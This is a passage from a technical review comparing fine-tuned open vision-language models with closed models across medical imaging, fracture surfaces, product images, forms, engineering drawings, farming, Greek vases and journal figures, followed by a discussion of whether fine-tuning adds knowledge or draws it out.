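score = μ + β·G + d + f + m + ε

where μ is a baseline, G is 1 for a general model and 0 for a medical one, and d, f and m allow for differences between datasets, model families and individual models. The last term, ε, is the remaining error. The number of interest is β, the general models' average advantage. The table gives it in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

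| Comparison | Diagnosis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model tuned | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| Only the general model tuned | +18 (5 to 31) | +9 (3 to 14) |
| Both tuned, on types of image unfamiliar to the medical model | +5 (−1 to 11) | +6 (0 to 11) |

Without tuning, the medical models were better than the general models at answering questions and possibly at diagnosis. After light tuning, the general models did better than the untuned medical ones. The researchers tuned only the general models for the test, so the middle row is a practical comparison, like the usual one between a tuned open model and a prompted closed one. However, some medical models had already been trained on the same collections. MedGemma's training data, for example, included two of the radiology question sets. Tuned Gemma 3 and untuned MedGemma performed about equally well on question answering.

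The bottom row covers types of image that the medical models had seen rarely or never, such as scanning-laser pictures of the retina. Medical training gave them no advantage on these, and the general models may have been slightly better. But both kinds of model had just been trained on images from the same datasets as the test images, so the results show how well models learn a new type of image. They don't show how well the models would do on images from another hospital.

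Sellergren and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned both MedGemma and Gemma 3. The two results are compatible because the three tasks in their study used X-rays, tissue images and skin images, which were all well covered in MedGemma's training. A medical model is probably the better starting point when the hospital's images resemble the model's training data and labelled examples are scarce.

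Zhong and colleagues lightly tuned general models on 1,600 of MedXpertQA's image questions and tested them on the other 400. The tuned models still scored below o3, even though an in-distribution test should favour them.

### Newer closed models

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old baseline. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google repeated its tests with Gemini 3 Pro and MedGemma 1.5, an updated 4-billion-parameter model.

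| Test | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 70.0 | 42.7 | 59.1 |
| Retinas | 75.3 | 76.8 | 27.7 | 63.4 |
| X-rays, CheXpert | 49.9 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 51.2 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 84.0 |

MedGemma 27B's lead over Gemini fell from 47.6 points to 11.9 on retinal images and from 28.9 to 12.5 on tissue slides. On CheXpert, it went from leading to trailing by 1.3 points. The comparison may still favour MedGemma, because Google adjusted MedGemma 1.5's prompts by hand using training and validation data and does not describe doing the same for Gemini. Google also changed some prompts between the two rounds of tests, which may account for part of Gemini's improvement.

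On MedXpertQA's text and image questions combined, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%, compared with 26.8% for MedGemma 27B and 26.4% for MedGemma 1.5.

Fine-tuning can nearly close a large gap when the task is narrow. In one of Google's new tests, models had to draw a box around a part of the body on a chest X-ray. The score is the area where the model's box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Gemma 3 4B averaged 5.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 39.1%. MedGemma 1.5, whose training included 39,968 examples from the same collection, averaged 38.0%, which reduced the gap from 33.4 points to 1.1.

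MedGemma 1.5 also beat Gemini 3 Pro at writing X-ray reports, by 27.2 to 20.8 on RadGraph F1, which compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original. This lead is harder to interpret because the score also depends on a report's style. When Google ran the same test on the first MedGemma, it used an earlier checkpoint, partly because that checkpoint followed the style of the original reports more closely. A single radiologist also compared 306 of that model's reports with the originals and judged that 81% would lead to the same or a better clinical decision, but the radiologist knew which reports the model had written.

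Independent evidence is less favourable to MedGemma. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark of degraded medical images, allows a direct comparison with GPT-4o. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for the benchmark's three perception categories and three clinical reasoning categories.

| Model | Perception | Clinical reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
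| MedGemma 4B | 46.7 | 23.2 | 35.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 41.3 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

Both MedGemma models trail GPT-4o overall, and they trail GPT-5 by much more in reasoning than in perception. MedGemma 27B beat GPT-4o in one reasoning category, diagnosis, by 42.4% to 37.4%. On treatment questions, however, it scored 11.5%, against 46.1% for GPT-4o and 78.8% for GPT-5. These treatment scores are rough, because they are all close to multiples of 1/52, which suggests there were only about 52 such questions. The degraded images may also put MedGemma at a disadvantage if most of its training images were clear.

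*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was markedly better than GPT-4o at using images to refine its conclusions on expert-level questions, which fits with its large lead in clinical reasoning. Its accuracy on brain tumours was only moderate, so a specialised open model may still be able to compete there.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or a current Claude model. They also predate MedGemma 2, whose newer base model may have changed both the gap with closed models before medical training and the gain from that training.

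## Evidence from science, engineering, farming and cultural heritage

Outside radiology and pathology, fine-tuned open models have also beaten closed ones at recognising features in specialised images and extracting information from documents and drawings. Results are more mixed on questions that need knowledge or reasoning. Nearly all of these tests used data from the same source as the training data, and several of the closed models were small or already old.

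### Recognising features in images

The surface of a broken metal part shows how it failed. Tiny cup-shaped dimples mean that the metal stretched before it tore, while fine parallel ridges usually mean that a crack grew a little each time the part was loaded. In *Fine-tuning a vision-language model for fracture-surface morphology recognition*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct to recognise such features.

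The researchers collected 13,168 fracture images from the scientific literature and had the closed model GPT-5.2 label them, giving it the relevant passages from each image's source paper as well. They then searched by hand for more images of rare features and added rotated copies, which suit this task because a fracture surface has no right way up. Both steps improved recognition of the less common features.

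The test used 100 images labelled by people. The researchers measured precision, the share of reported features that were actually in the image. The tuned model scored 0.92, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.78, GPT-5.5 0.58 and the base model 0.35. Both closed models ran at a high reasoning setting.

The model trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat the newer GPT-5.5, probably because GPT-5.2 could read the papers' descriptions of each fracture, whereas a model taking the test has to work from the picture. Training on those labels passed some of the authors' expertise to a model that doesn't need their text. People labelled the test images, so the score doesn't just measure agreement with GPT-5.2.

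However, precision does not account for the features a model misses. A model that named only the most obvious feature in each image could score very well, so the tuned model's lead does not show that it finds more features. The lead over Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model named one feature per image, a 14-point difference would occur less than 1% of the time between equally good models. But if the test images, like the training images, came from published papers, the two sets would closely resemble each other, and images from a laboratory's own microscope might be rather different.

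Naming the features is only the first step in finding out why a part broke. Liu and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned model to identify the features and a closed model for the broader reasoning.

In *What Matters when Building Vision Language Models for Product Image Analysis?*, Trabelsi, Zontak and colleagues at Amazon built a model for analysing product images. It follows the LLaVA design, with a frozen SigLIP encoder and the open language model Mistral 7B. Its fine-tuning data was 40% general image questions and 60% product questions.

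The first test has 1,214 yes-or-no questions about whether a product image supports a claim. For a bag of almonds, the claim might be "good source of fiber". The correct answer is no because the packet doesn't mention fibre, even though almonds are a good source of it. The second has 440,000 multiple-choice questions in which a model must pick the right catalogue term for, say, the style of a dress.

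Amazon restricts publishing its absolute scores, so the researchers report each score as a difference from an undisclosed number. Readers can still compare the models with each other.

| Test | Untuned LLaVA | Tuned model | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the image | +12.3 | +29.4 | +20.0 | – |
| Catalogue terms, average of 53 tasks | −5.5 | +34.2 | +5.1 | +11.5 |
| Colour (17 options) | +30.8 | +40.0 | +35.6 | +32.7 |
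| Dress occasion (6 options) | +12.8 | +37.6 | +6.0 | +27.3 |
| Dress style (23 options) | −29.2 | +20.4 | −14.6 | −5.5 |

The headline leads of 9.4% and 29.13% are both over Gemini Pro. GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger closed model on catalogue terms, and the tuned model led it by 22.8 points. The researchers optimised the closed models' prompts. Giving Gemini four worked examples also raised its catalogue average by 12 points, which cut the tuned model's lead over it to about 17 points.

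The tuned model led the better closed model by only 4.3 points on colour but by almost 26 on dress style. Most people agree on colour names, but a model needs Amazon's catalogue to learn how the company separates its 23 dress styles. Much of the training therefore seems to have taught the model Amazon's labels. That is useful to Amazon, but it is weak evidence that the tuned model understands pictures of dresses better than GPT-4 Turbo does.

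The model also improved mainly on the kind of question in its training data. Adding catalogue questions to general training raised its score on the first test by only about 4 points. Also adding yes-or-no questions from that test's own training set brought the total gain to 19.5 points.

A company might also have to compress such a model before using it in a shop. Trabelsi and colleagues stored each of its weights in four bits so that it could run on a consumer graphics card. With the best compression method, its lead over Gemini fell from 8.9 points to 0.8 on the first test and from 29.6 to 13.6 on the second. The model that scores best in a published comparison may therefore be noticeably better than the one a company can afford to run.

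### Reading documents and drawings

Extracting information from a document requires less outside knowledge than naming a fracture feature, because the answer is on the page. The difficulty is finding the answer, reading it and reporting it in the required form.

In *RAPTOR+*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL to read the forms that British family doctors use to refer patients urgently for suspected bowel cancer, which clerks often have to copy by hand. The models were meant to read each field and draw a box around the evidence, so that a clinician could check it quickly. The researchers used 176 forms for training and 47 others for testing. All the forms were synthetic, with handwriting, crossings-out and missing entries, and the two sets shared no templates or patient scenarios.

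The researchers used two measures to judge the boxes. If P is the area of the model's box and G the area of the correct one, they are

IoU = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

IoP = area(P ∩ G) / area(P)

IoU is the measure that Google used for MedGemma 1.5's boxes on chest X-rays. IoP divides the overlap by the area of the model's box alone. Suppose the correct box surrounds a whole line of handwriting and the model's box surrounds only the 40% of it that contains the test result. The IoU is 0.4 and the IoP is 1. A box needed a score above 0.5 to pass, so this one would fail on IoU, the stricter measure, and pass on IoP. The table gives the percentage of fields for which each model both read the value correctly and drew a box that passed.

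| Model | Correct value | Correct value and strict box | Correct value and looser box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6 | 1.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, untuned | 95.3 | 8.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 88.4 | 6.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 96.1 | 60.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, tuned | 90.1 | 25.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, tuned | 88.3 | 21.0 | 32.9 |

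On reading alone, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched Claude. Tuning raised its score by 7.7 points, which closed a 6.8-point gap, but the resulting 0.9-point lead on 47 forms is too small to show that it reads better. The untuned 32-billion-parameter model did about as well. The two smaller tuned models still read less accurately than either closed model.

The tuned model's advantage is in showing where it found each value. It leads Gemini by 59 points on the strict measure but by 34 on the looser one. Gemini often pointed to the right area but drew a box of a different size from the annotators' boxes. Unlike the closed models, the tuned model had 176 training forms that showed how the annotators drew theirs. The untuned Qwen3-VL-32B also comes within 15 points of the tuned model on the looser measure.

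Claude's boxes are harder to explain. It drew one for 81.9% of the fields, but almost none were in the right place. Abioye and colleagues argue that this is worse than drawing no boxes, since a clinician would look at the wrong part of the form for nearly every field. Claude read 95% of the values correctly, so a mismatch in coordinates might be part of the cause, although the researchers did convert each model's coordinates to a common scale.

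Engineering drawings pose a similar problem with less familiar symbols. These standard symbols, called geometric dimensioning and tolerancing, specify how far a part may depart from its ideal shape, for example how flat a face must be. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Model for Automated Engineering Drawing Information Extraction*, had experts annotate these symbols in 400 drawings. They fine-tuned Florence-2, an open model with only 0.23 billion parameters, on four-fifths of the data and used the rest for validation. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt without examples.

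The researchers trained three versions, with one, two or four questions about each drawing. Recall is the share of the real entries that a model finds, and F1 combines it with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 25.4 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.0 | 37.3 | 40.4 |
| Florence-2, one question per drawing | 60.8 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
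| Florence-2, two questions per drawing | 71.7 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| Florence-2, four questions per drawing | 76.7 | 51.3 | 61.5 |

Khan and colleagues report this as a 52.40% improvement in F1 over the best closed model. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 21 points. They also report a 43.15% reduction in hallucination, but they define hallucination as one minus precision, so it isn't a separate result.

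Florence-2 clearly beat both closed models, although it still missed almost half of the entries and did worse on drawings with many entries. It is less clear how much of its lead comes from reading the symbols better, because an answer counted only if it matched the experts' annotation exactly, and Florence-2 had been trained on the required format. GPT-4o-mini then corrected any remaining formatting errors in Florence-2's output. One or two examples in the prompt might have helped the closed models a lot.

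The large effect of adding questions also calls for some caution. The version with one question per drawing barely beat Claude. More questions about the same drawings may have given the model more useful training. But if the researchers split the questions at random, rather than the drawings, some drawings would have appeared in both training and validation. They describe the validation data as unseen, which suggests they avoided this.

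More recent general models still have difficulty with such drawings. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), who built MechVQA, a set of 21,000 questions about mechanical drawings, describe multimodal models as brittle on them. They attribute this to dense annotations, weak knowledge of the field and unreliable reasoning about how the different views of a part fit together. A small tuned model may therefore still have an advantage at extracting symbols, but reasoning about the part is harder than the task Florence-2 learned.

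### Answering questions that need knowledge

Fine-tuning did much less for questions about farming. *AgMMU* (Gauba, Pi and colleagues, 2025) draws on 116,231 online conversations in which American gardeners and farmers asked university-linked experts for help. A typical question includes the user's photographs and asks what is wrong with a plant or what to do about it. The researchers turned some of the conversations into 5,460 test questions and extracted 205,399 facts from others for a training set called AgBase-200K.

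The table shows some of the scores before any tuning. A small open model, Qwen-7B, graded the open-ended answers, giving partial credit.

| Model | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 15.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.3 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.4 | 64.2 |

All the models did far worse on the open-ended questions than on the multiple-choice ones. The order of GPT-4o and Gemini also reverses between the two columns. GPT-4o generated the incorrect options for the multiple-choice questions, which may have made those questions easier for it, so the open-ended scores are probably the better comparison. The open models were also at a disadvantage because they received only the first image for each question, although questions had more than two images on average.

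Gauba and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on AgBase-200K and LLaVA's original instruction data. They report an average improvement of 4.7% in one place and an improvement of up to 3.1% in another. Even if the larger figure means percentage points on the open-ended questions, LLaVA would reach only about 15.1, which is above Claude 3 Haiku but below GPT-4o and well below Gemini 1.5 Pro. They write in their introduction that tuning made an open model outperform strong closed models on almost all types of question, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

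The types of mistake may explain why the gain was small. The researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning for 150 wrong answers and had people classify the errors. In 56.5% of cases the model lacked the necessary knowledge, and in 18.5% it misread the image. It corrected another 22.8% when it reasoned step by step. Labelled photographs can teach a model to see a spot on a leaf, but the experts' answers also require many facts about treatments, seasons and regions. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old and fairly weak base model, so a current one might gain more or need less training.

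The opposite seems to hold for questions about ancient Greek pottery. Ge, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *VaseVQA*, compiled 67,614 questions and answers about vases and split them four to one into training and test sets. The questions cover a vase's fabric (the regional ware, such as Athenian), painting technique, shape, date, painter, decoration and where it was found. The researchers trained the open Qwen2.5-VL-3B to imitate the answers, updating all its weights, and then applied reinforcement learning to produce a model they call VaseVL.

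The table gives scores in per cent for every question type except decoration. The scoring allows for small spelling differences and gives partial credit for dates that are nearly right.

| Question | Base model | After imitation | VaseVL | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 0.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 | 9.4 |
| Technique | 0.0 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| Shape | 0.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 26.2 |
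| Where found | 0.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 12.4 |
| Date | 14.9 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 47.2 | 17.4 |
| Painter | 0.0 | 57.0 | 60.8 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Average | 2.6 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

The average rose by 73 points, one of the largest gains in any of these studies, but part of that gain has little to do with knowledge of pottery. Most vases in such collections are either black-figure or red-figure, so a model that understood the question about technique should get many right by guessing. The base model got almost none right, which suggests that it was answering in the wrong format. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on technique but very badly on fabric, perhaps because it took "fabric" to mean the material. Briefly explaining the terms or giving an example of each answer could have changed the closed models' scores considerably.

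Some answers also cannot be worked out from the picture. In one published example, the correct answer to where a vase was found is "not available". A model that learns to predict which details are missing from an archive will score well on such questions without knowing more about vases.

The closed models compared were both small and inexpensive, so the result does not show that VaseVL matches GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini scored 7 points higher than VaseVL on dates. VaseVL's 21-point lead on painters is more impressive, since naming a painter requires examining the style closely and knowing who worked in it.

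Imitation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It worked best on fabric and technique, and less well on dates, painters and decoration, where the model has to combine several clues. The researchers added reinforcement learning to address this. They scored each answer with

R = w · [β · s₁ + (1 − β) · s₂]

where s₁ is the number of keywords that the answer shares with the reference, divided by the number of different keywords in the two together, and s₂ measures how similar they are in meaning. The weight β depends on the type of question, and w is larger for types on which the model was weak. If the reference mentions a satyr, a lyre and a staff, and the model mentions a satyr, a lyre and a horse, they share two of four keywords and s₁ is 0.5.

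This raised the average by another 1.5 points and the score on painters by almost 4. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage averaged only 11.4%, as one would expect from a method that needs the model to get some answers right by itself.

For decoration, the researchers measured how many of the model's words appeared in the reference description. This score rose from 2.6 to 9.8 out of 100, which is still very low, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4o-mini. The reward also counted shared words, so some of the gain may come from matching the reference's wording. However, a separate language model rated the answers higher after reinforcement learning.

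### Interpreting scientific figures

An earlier study shows how widely wording and quality can diverge. In *MMSCI*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 742,273 figures from articles in *Nature Communications*, covering 72 scientific subjects, and used about a million examples from these articles to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B. The test articles were separate from the training articles but came from the same journal.

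In the multiple-choice part, models matched figures with captions, or parts of a figure with parts of its caption. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 72.9% to 87.5%, above both GPT-4o and human experts. The training data included about 245,000 examples of the same matching tasks, so the fine-tuned model had much more exposure to this format than GPT-4o or the experts did.

The result was different for caption writing, where tuning brought the wording closer to the journal's but did not make the captions better at explaining the figures. When the models were given only the figure, without the article's abstract, tuning raised a measure of word overlap with the published caption from 3.6 to 19.1. But when GPT-4o rated a sample of 200 captions on a scale of 1 to 5, the model's average score fell from 3.39 to 3.21 after tuning.

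*S1-VL* (2026) describes S1-VL-32B, a more recent model aimed directly at reasoning, which ScienceOne AI trained from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. The model can reason in text or write short programs to crop, enlarge or mark up an image and then analyse the result. This helps with dense charts and microscope images, where a detail may be too small to see at first.

Training had four stages. The developers first used 685,000 examples from mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy, geography and biology, mixed with some general material. They then added 60,000 worked solutions to hard problems and 72,000 examples of working with images. The third stage applied reinforcement learning to 20,000 problems that an earlier version of the model had solved in fewer than four of ten attempts. The last used 10,000 image tasks, and scored each properly formatted, correct answer with

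R = 0.5 + 0.3 · c + 0.1 · e + 0.1 · u

where c measures whether the reasoning and the cropped image support the answer, e is highest when the model edits the image exactly once, and u is 1 if it edits the image at all. Wrong answers get nothing. The developers wanted the model to edit images only when this helps, and they converted training examples with pointless edits into plain reasoning. Even so, a correct answer without any edit can score at most 0.8 under this formula, while one with a single edit can score 1. The final stage therefore gives the model some reason to crop an image when it doesn't need to.

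ScienceOne AI compared S1-VL-32B with other models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on 13 benchmarks. It reports that S1-VL-32B scored highest on all five tests of working with images, most of which involve finding small details in large pictures. The model also scored highest on a physics test and on VRSBench, which uses satellite and aerial images. For scientific reasoning in general, the developers claim only that its performance approaches that of the leading models.

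S1-VL's lead on detailed images is hard to interpret unless the closed models could also crop and enlarge them. The base model matters too, because Qwen3-VL was already strong on multimodal science and mathematics before this training. Still, S1-VL suggests that an open model can get close to the closed models of 2025 on scientific reasoning if it starts from a strong base and is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Few university groups could prepare that much data for one field.

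### Starting gaps and tuning gains

Where the scores allow, the table compares the starting gap with the gain from tuning, both in percentage points. The starting gap is the strongest closed model's lead over the untuned open model on each test, so a negative gap means the open model was already ahead. For the product images, the table uses untuned LLaVA in place of the base model. For the farming questions, it uses the larger of the two gains that Gauba and colleagues report.

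| Test | Strongest closed model | Starting gap | Tuning gain | Same source as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture features, precision | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 57 | possibly |
| Product images, claims | Gemini Pro | 7.7 | 17.1 | yes |
| Product images, catalogue terms | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.9 | 39.7 | yes |
| Referral forms, reading | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | yes, with new templates |
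| Referral forms, reading and strict box | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.0 | 54.4 | yes, with new templates |
| Farming, open-ended questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6 | 4.7 | yes, with new conversations |
| Greek vases, average | GPT-4o-mini | 63.9 | 73.2 | yes |
| Journal figures, multiple choice | GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | under 14.6 | 14.6 | yes, with new articles |

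## Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or only draws it out

Fine-tuning does both, but it usually needs far fewer examples to draw out what a model has already learned than to add new knowledge. This may be why the gains were large for fracture surfaces and small for farming questions.

There are two competing accounts of what fine-tuning does. In the first, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, the initial training on web-scale data, and instruction tuning mainly teaches it what a good answer looks like. If so, a weak base model limits what tuning can achieve. In the second, enough data from a field teaches the model new facts and new visual categories, so the tuned model can do much better than its base model.

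### The imitation studies of 2023

Studies of text models supported the first account. In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with Meta's open LLaMA models. It used two kinds of training data: a broad mixture of conversations with ChatGPT, and about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

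| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the broadly trained model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the training lowered its factual score. The model had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Training on short questions closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Much of that gain probably came from practice at giving short answers, because the training questions resembled the test questions in form. The broad training may also have lowered scores partly by encouraging long answers, since the test required an exact match.

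Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning helps a model draw on knowledge it already has, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. They added that vision-language models trained on OpenAI's outputs might have the same weakness. One example seems to be the tuned model that copied the wording of *Nature Communications* captions without explaining the figures any better.

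Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained open text models on 12 instruction datasets. They reported that the best model in each evaluation reached on average 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. These averages combine results from different models. The best single model, Tülu 65B, averaged 56.7, which is about 78% of ChatGPT's 72.3 and 65% of GPT-4's 86.9.

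The base model mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, the average score rose with the amount of text each had seen in pretraining:

| Base model | Pretraining text (tokens) | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

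Tuning also raised scores on factual knowledge less in larger models. It added 13.3 points to LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but only 0.5 to LLaMA-65B's. The small model scored only slightly above chance before tuning, so it may mostly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The two teams disagreed about imitation data, however. Wang and colleagues found that it could improve models significantly if it covered a wide enough range of skills. In their tests, training on shared ChatGPT conversations raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. Gudibande and colleagues had found no benefit from similar data on any of their benchmarks.

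These percentages are out of date. Open-model developers have since built much better base models, as both papers recommended, and Qwen3.6-27B, without fine-tuning, outscores GPT-4o on the general image questions described earlier.

### What later text studies changed

The first account became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that people have disagreed about it partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" precisely. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task:

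C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain training examples, small added matrices or a prompt. If it is short, the model already held most of what the task needs. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. A model fresh from pretraining could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance. General post-training, the tuning that developers do before release, cut this by several orders of magnitude.

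This supports the view that fine-tuning only draws out knowledge when the skill is one that pretraining covers well. It also suggests that this view should fail when a task depends on thousands of facts that the model has never seen and cannot work out, because any program that solves the task has to contain those facts.

Two studies have tested what happens when the training data contain facts the model does not already know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, they also gave more false answers about other things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that the model learned the question format in the first one or two passes through the data and reached 93% on held-out questions. It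 then began to learn the new facts, and its held-out score fell by about 15 points. The score stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out of the training data.

So fine-tuning can store new facts, contrary to the strictest version of the first account, but it does so slowly and can damage facts the model had already learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that mixing in old material only partly prevents the damage.

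Post-training also changes more than format. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the surface-level part of what post-training teaches. That part was enough to make answers safer and less toxic, but not to match full post-training on school mathematics or a test of truthfulness. Post-training can even make information harder to use. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), some models, including Gemma 3, had less information available when answering than they did before post-training, so the hypothesis held for how they represented a text but not for the whole model.

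### Teaching a vision-language model new facts

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*. They collected 9,422 items about news and newly notable things from 2024 onwards, such as the Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car. Each training example paired one image with a short summary. The model then had to answer a question about a different image, such as which company makes the car shown. This required it to recognise the car and recall the fact.

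The researchers used two open models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, because these could not have learned the facts already. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. GPT-4.1 is a closed model that the researchers did not train.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.9 | 5.8 | – |
| LoRA | 15.2 | 7.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.0 | 10.2 | – |
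| Best retrieval method, or web search for GPT-4.1 | 40.7 | 32.8 | 39.6 |
| Correct text supplied in the prompt | 56.1 | 49.0 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning did add knowledge, but little of it was usable. Full fine-tuning raised LLaVA's score by 13 points and Qwen-VL-Chat's by only 4. On LLaVA, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by this measure but not on F1, which penalises extra words. LoRA's F1 score was 18.3, and full fine-tuning's was 15.2.

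The training data were part of the problem, because one picture and one summary give a model little chance to learn what a car looks like from other angles or to answer a differently framed question about the same fact. Jiang and colleagues found that adding one more real photograph per item raised accuracy on new things like the car by 43% in relative terms, while adding a rewritten description raised accuracy on the whole set by 11%. Mechanical changes, such as rotating the image or swapping in synonyms, made the results worse, although rotated copies had helped with fracture surfaces.

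Newer models, or models trained on better data, may score higher. OpenAI's tuned models did much better on new facts in the text-only experiment described earlier, but they had trained directly on questions and answers and did not have to recognise anything in a picture.

### Separating recall from reasoning

A model can learn a field's facts and still be unable to use them. Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) studied this at Hitachi, using only text, in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* Their field was very small, consisting of the manuals and other documents for JP1, a Hitachi product for managing IT systems. They continued pretraining the open Qwen2.5-72B on 193 of these documents, mixed with general Japanese text, and then trained it on 12,305 questions and answers generated from the manuals.

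The test was ten real customer questions that support staff had passed on to experts. To answer one, a model has to recall the relevant facts, reason from them to a conclusion and write a full reply. The researchers asked each question in three ways:

- With no help, so the model had to do all three steps.
- With the relevant facts from the manuals in the prompt, so it had to reason and write.
- With the correct conclusions in the prompt, so it only had to write.

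If giving a model the result of a step raises its score, the model was having trouble with that step. After training, the model did as well without help as the base model did when given the facts, so the training had solved the recall problem. But only 39% of the trained model's answers were correct. Giving it the conclusions raised this considerably, though not to 100%, so both reasoning and writing remained difficult. GPT-4o exceeded 90% when given the conclusions, so writing was much less of a problem for it.

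The experiment also suggests that one stage of training can add knowledge while another draws it out. When the researchers cut the question-and-answer stage from three passes to one, the model predicted the manuals' text better but did slightly worse on direct questions about the facts. Training on the documents apparently stored the facts, and training on questions made them easier to retrieve.

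Ten questions from one product are too few to give precise figures. An expert also rated each model's answers to 20 questions and found 10 of the trained model's answers useful, compared with 8 of GPT-4o's and 7 of the base model's. None of the answers was good enough to send unchanged.

### Supplying facts through retrieval

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model the facts when it needs them. Suppose a farmer photographs a diseased leaf and asks how to treat it. Retrieval typically works as follows:

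1. In advance, software divides a collection, such as plant-disease manuals and labelled photographs, into short passages and images. An encoder turns each item into a vector.
2. When the question arrives, the encoder turns the photograph, the question or both into a vector q.
3. The software compares q with the vector d of each stored item, often by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). This is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
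4. It puts the few items with the highest similarity into the prompt, together with the photograph and the question.
5. The model reads all of this and writes an answer.

The search can fail to find the relevant information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA scored 37.3% on news but only 9.5% on new things when the search used text alone, probably because a question about "the car in the image" does not name the car. With image search alone, it scored 19.3% on news and 31.8% on new things. With both, it scored just over 40% on each.

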